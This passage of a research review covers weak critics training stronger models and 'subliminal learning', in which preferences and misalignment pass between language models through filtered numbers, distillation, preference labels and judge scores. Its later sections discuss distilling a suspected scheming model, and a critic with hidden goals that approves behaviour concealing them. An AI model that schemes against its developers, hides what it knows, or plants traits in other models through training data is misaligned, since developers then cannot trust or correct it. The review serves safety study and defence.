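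The researchers trained one pair of models on multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and another on following instructions, which they tested with IFEval. The table shows average accuracy over eight answers to each question, without a critic.

| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | Before | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
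| IFEval | Phi-4 (14B) | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |

The improvement in following instructions is fairly convincing, although the score dipped to 64.8% midway through training before recovering. The improvement in science had mostly disappeared by the end of training. At its peak, it amounted to about five more correct answers on the 121 test questions, and the researchers chose that peak using the same test questions. They had only 129 questions for training, so a larger set might give a steadier result.

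Jin and colleagues argue that critiques are a better use of a weak model than labels, but they didn't train a strong model on weak labels to test this. They also didn't compare OPCD with GRPO or with fine-tuning on the strong model's own correct answers, though either would be possible with the answer key that the filter already uses. Without these comparisons, it isn't clear how much the weak model's critiques contributed. When a weaker model wrote the revisions for Critique-GRPO, a program also had to select the useful ones.

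In a separate test, Critique-RL paired a trained 7B critic with a 72B actor. The actor's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 79.1% to 80.3%, and 89.2% of the critic's verdicts were correct. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions unlike the critic's training questions, the actor's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, but only 46.6% of the verdicts were correct. A critic that called every answer wrong would have been correct 79% of the time. Critics trained by the other methods did even worse, at 21% to 23%, about what they would have scored by approving every answer.

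### What wrong critiques do

Before training any models, Jin and colleagues tested the effect of bad critiques. Phi-4 answered each question several times, Phi-4-mini critiqued the answers, and Phi-4 revised them. The researchers then picked one critique per question and used it for all of that question's attempts. Where available, the "helpful" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "harmful" critique was one that had done the opposite. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right.

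| What Phi-4 saw before revising | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| A separate critique of each answer | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| One helpful critique | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| One random critique | 72.2% | 83.0% |
| One harmful critique | 68.2% | 81.6% |

On the science questions, harmful critiques lowered the score of the strong model, Phi-4, below that of its first answers. Part of the drop came from using the same critique for every attempt, since a random critique also lowered the score. The other four points came from choosing a harmful critique. Phi-4 evidently followed some of the harmful critiques, even though they came from a model about a quarter of its size.

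On IFEval, the model's revised answers scored 9 points higher than its first answers even when the critiques were harmful. Most of that gain probably came from rereading the instructions, but the experiment didn't test revision without a critique, so this is unconfirmed. Counting a question as solved if any attempt is right also rewards varied answers. With 16 attempts at a four-option question, random guessing would succeed 99% of the time. The increase on GPQA from 83.8% to 90.4% with 16 attempts could therefore reflect more varied answers as well as better reasoning. With one attempt, the score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

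Models can be swayed by much less than a detailed critique. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges first assessed the work of AI agents, then were shown a remark that contradicted their verdict, from someone who admitted having only skimmed the work. The remark overturned an average of 11% of initially correct verdicts across judges and datasets, ranging from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 14% for Qwen3-235B. An expert's firm opinion had a stronger effect. Similarly, *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) finds that misleading tool results are most dangerous to agents when they keep coming and the agent has no chance to recover.

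Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a judge benefits from a critic. A strong model answered programming and logic problems and also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

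In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less once they had a critic's opinion, and treated it as testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it judges better than the recipient and the recipient checks what it says. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and their critics were stronger than the judges. If their conclusion also applies to revisions, a weak critic can help a strong model only where it finds mistakes better than the strong model does. Critique-RL's small critic may have met that condition on competition problems, but its verdicts on TheoremQA were too poor to trust.

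### Whether the overseers were out of their depth

Testing a claim about oversight requires tasks that the overseer can't judge, but researchers still need the true answers to measure the results. They can meet both requirements by using the true answers only for measurement, as Kenton and colleagues did in their debate experiments. OPCD, however, uses them to choose its training data. Its filter removes critiques that lead to wrong revisions before the strong model trains on them, even though the weak model may not be able to tell which answers are right. The experiments therefore test whether a strong model can learn from a weak model's filtered critiques, but not whether a weak overseer could have done the filtering.

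The instruction-following test, IFEval, is even further from real oversight. A program can check its requirements, such as a word limit, and a small model or a person could check many of them too. The science questions are closer to real oversight because they are hard for a 1.7B model, but the gains on them were small and short-lived.

A stricter experiment would replace the answer key with the weak model's own judgment of the revisions, and use the key only at the end. The filter would then let some misleading critiques into the training data by mistake. The strong model could also learn to write answers whose faults the weak model misses, much as policies learned to fool the judge in RLAIF. Critique-RL's results suggest that the weak model's ability to judge answers would limit such a method more than its ability to give advice would. Even after being trained to judge answers, Critique-RL's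 critics did better when they were told which answers were wrong.

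## Hidden traits carried by demonstrations and by a judge's scores

A careful reader can spot a critic's mistakes, but a model can also pick up traits from its teacher that no reader would notice, because the training text shows no sign of them. In several experiments from 2026, students picked up the teacher's traits even when they trained only on their own answers and the teacher wrote nothing for them to copy.

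### A preference hidden in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write number sequences. They filtered out any visible reference to owls, then fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the numbers, without the prompt. The copy came to prefer owls too. Code and reasoning traces also carried traits, and training on harmless-looking text from a misaligned teacher (one inclined to unsafe or harmful behavior) could make the student model misaligned.

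The effect is real but unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), teachers given a preference in their prompt passed it on clearly in only one of four models. The student may also pick up a neighboring trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gave teachers one of 30 favorite colors, cities or animals and measured how much more likely each of the 30 answers became in the student. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher whose favorite color was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". A test for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss what the student learned.

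### A shift along one internal direction

While a model reads text, it represents it internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Blank and colleagues measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" changes them on average:

v = mean of (activations with the cat prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

Adding v to the model's activations, a technique called steering, can produce the preference without the prompt. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as v. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference, but not all of it.

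In their explanation, the shift changes what the model says about animals and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in ways peculiar to that model. A student with the same internals can predict the numbers better by making the same shift, which also gives it the preference. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a similar account, in which many training examples each give a weak push along the trait's direction and the pushes add up.

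Blank and colleagues also concluded that the effect requires low-rank training, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights, and an optimizer that sets a separate step size for each weight. Tang, Anand and Paulo produced the effect without either in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), so neither is necessary, though they may make transfer easier.

### How much a shared starting model matters

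If the signal is specific to one model, it should not pass to another. Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia models of 160 million parameters, some of which shared their random initial weights or the order of their training text. They trained many students on numbers from each kind of teacher and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points.

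| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting model therefore makes hidden traits transfer much more strongly, but it isn't essential. The largest effects between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in practice.

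The signal can also be simpler than a model's peculiar style. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. The random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models.

On-policy distillation depended less on the teacher and student starting from the same model. When students trained this way on ordinary text, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is partly because the teacher assigns a probability to the word "bear" at every position, even if the text never mentions bears. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer, though some remained when the teacher and student started from the same model.

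### Misalignment passed on through grades

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment passes from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless love of bears. They made the teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The student started as the original model and trained on harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote answers to the general prompts, another model removed any that looked misaligned. The table shows how often the student's test answers were coherent but misaligned, compared with 6.7% before training and 83.3% for the teachers.

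| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On the general prompts, students that wrote their own answers became more misaligned than students that copied the teacher's. The researchers then removed misaligned answers from the student's own text before each update. This discarded 15% to 20% of the answers but barely changed the result, so training had evidently not just reinforced a few bad answers that the student already gave.

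The choice of prompts mattered more than who wrote the answers. Training on mathematics problems transferred far less misalignment, even with six times as many examples. But some misalignment still transferred when the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the official solutions, which the teacher hadn't written, and 21.8% of the student's test answers were then misaligned.

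### Traits in a judge's choices and scores

A judge that picks the better of two answers gives the student much less information than a probability for every token. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judge's choices can still carry a preference. Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a second copy, prompted to love a particular animal, served as the judge. The researchers treated the list that this instruction made most likely as chosen and the one it made least likely as rejected. They trained one student on these choices with Direct Preference Optimization and another on the same choices reversed.

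The first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second on 96% of 50 questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas. The effect was much less reliable when the researchers asked the judge directly which list it preferred. The first student then gave the judge's animal the higher probability on only 12% of questions for lions and none for cats, so any shift in preference for those two animals was in the wrong direction.

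In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether hidden traits can pass through a judge's scores in GRPO. The students were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each student's judge was its starting model, given a favorite animal by a prompt or by fine-tuning. The students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, under rules that excluded the animals' names. The reward was the log probability that the judge assigned to the list, and the student never saw any text from the judge.

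GRPO shifts a student's preferences for many reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. To cancel these, Kim and Choi trained students in pairs that had the same starting weights and prompts, but whose judges loved different animals. Write B for the average log probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, over 40 questions. The measure of transfer was

S = ½ × (change in B with the first judge − change in B with the second judge)

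If B rises by 0.09 with an otter-loving judge and by 0.02 with a beaver-loving one, S is 0.035. The first student's odds of "otter" over "beaver" are then e^0.07, or about 1.07, times the second's.

After 80 training steps, 18 of 46 combinations of student, judge, type of list and animal pair showed transfer, all in the judge's direction. One of the 18 met only a looser statistical threshold. The effects were small, with odds ratios between 1.02 and 1.18. The animals that students named when they answered freely hardly changed, and none of those changes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

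A further control showed that the transfer depended on the difference between the two judges' scores. Kim and Choi had both judges score every list, then split each score into the average of the two and that judge's difference from the average. If one judge gives a list −20 and the other −22, the average is −21 and the differences are +1 and −1. When both students trained on the average alone, the transfer disappeared in both combinations tested, although the students changed as much as before.

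The scores carried the trait through accidental features of the lists. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and the animal in a judge's prompt also changed the size of the numbers it favored. To a first approximation, one update changes the student's preference by

change in B ∝ Σ A × k

where the sum runs over the lists, A is a list's advantage and k is how much B rises when the student becomes more likely to write that list. A judge can therefore have a strong preference that shows in its scores and still not pass it on, if the lists it favors have no consistent effect on B.

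This seems to be why other judges didn't transfer the trait. None of the 46 combinations with a judge from the other model family showed transfer, and neither did any of the 16 tests with 8B judges. These judges' animals still affected their scores, but the judges favored different lists. There may be an effect that the tests didn't detect, and the results from these two families don't rule out transfer between more closely related models.

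Kim and Choi also gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and again had them score only meaningless lists. At the end of training, four of 12 combinations had moved towards the judge's trait and two had moved away from it. Students' choices between descriptions of themselves moved towards the judge's trait by at most one percentage point.

These experiments show that a model can pick up hidden traits even when it trains on its own text, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary AI judges. Kim and Choi's reward is close to the teacher's grade in on-policy distillation, whereas most judges write a verdict or a mark out of ten. Meaningless lists also differ little in quality, so a judge's incidental preferences affect how it ranks them more than they would affect how it ranks essays or proofs.

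### Written critiques remain untested

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a critic passes on unrelated traits through written critiques. The closest evidence comes from paraphrasing. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used a teacher model that loved a particular animal to reword existing text, and kept only faithful paraphrases. Training on these paraphrases raised student models' preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike for it. Ordinary prose can therefore carry a hidden preference when something else determines its meaning, and the answer a critique discusses partly determines the critique's meaning.

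The risk probably depends on how training uses the critique. Critique Fine-Tuning and RLTF-FM train the student to predict the critic's words, so they should carry about as much risk as imitating a teacher's text. In Critique-GRPO, the student writes the revision, so a hidden trait would first have to change how the student revises. In SDPO, the trait would have to change the probabilities the student assigns after reading the critique. A critic from another model family might pass on less, but using one is not guaranteed to protect the student. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), recent work found transfer between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as critiques often do.

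A critic can also pass on a trait openly. A critic that favors flattery might repeatedly recommend a warmer tone, and a student trained to follow critiques would probably adopt it. A person reading the critiques could notice this pattern much more easily than someone reading a list of scores.

### Could distillation leave misalignment behind?

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes using distillation to make a model safer. Suppose developers have a powerful model they suspect of scheming, or secretly working against them, perhaps because its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating. They could take a weaker model they trust, such as the same model before reinforcement learning, and train it on the powerful model's work, hoping it learns the skills without the scheming. They could choose tasks on which the powerful model behaves well and filter out suspicious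 answers. The original training couldn't be so selective, because the model was also learning useful skills from tasks on which it cheated.

The proposal lists ways it could fail. The filter might miss some subtle sabotage. The text might reveal enough about the teacher for the student to develop similar internals, even if every answer is harmless. Or capable models might tend to become schemers whatever data they train on.

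Subliminal learning makes the worry about similar internals more concrete. It also suggests that an earlier version of the powerful model is a risky choice of student, because traits pass most easily between models with a shared starting point. Askin and colleagues used nearly this arrangement, and their students became far more misaligned even though the text was filtered. The students were still less misaligned than their teachers, and those trained on mathematics were much less misaligned, which gives some support to choosing the tasks carefully. In the same experiments, an aligned teacher could bring a misaligned student back close to its original behavior. None of the experiments tested a scheming model.

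Developers could also look for traits they hadn't thought of. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes comparing the changes that one teacher causes in students trained on different tasks. Each task should change the weights differently, while a hidden trait should appear in every student. Redwood Research suggests questioning the student during training, since it may realize that some of the teacher's work is sabotage before it learns to hide that it knows.

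### Could model-written feedback amplify a model's faults?

When a model supplies the feedback for its own training, or for that of a similar model, its blind spots carry over. Suppose a model gives 100 faulty answers and its critic can recognize the fault in 70 of them. If training removes 90% of those, 37 faulty answers remain, and the critic can recognize the fault in only 7. The model has improved, but the critic's reports now make it look much better than it is. Faults would increase only if the critic favored them. A critic with goals of its own could favor faults deliberately, by steering the student towards those goals and approving behavior that hides them.

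Repeated training with the same biased judge can strengthen or weaken the bias passed to students. Magistrali and colleagues gave their students a second round with the same judge and measured the gap between those trained on its normal choices and those trained on the reversed choices. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap widened for all three animals, by 65% for lions. With Direct Preference Optimization, it narrowed for all three, by 28% for lions.

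Model-written feedback has also worked reasonably well so far. Constitutional AI made answers less harmful even though many of the critiques were inaccurate. Software tests and reference answers can catch a critic's mistakes about the task, but they don't check for unrelated traits. Another safeguard is to have people make the final judgment, using model-written critiques to find flaws. This is slower, and it wouldn't reveal a preference hidden in the critic's wording.

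Kim and Choi suggest a check, before training begins, for judges that give scores. Developers would give the judge a named trait and then its opposite, and measure whether the differences in its scores would push the student towards the trait. In the tests with rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness, the check correctly identified three combinations that would show no transfer. It works only for traits that developers think to name.
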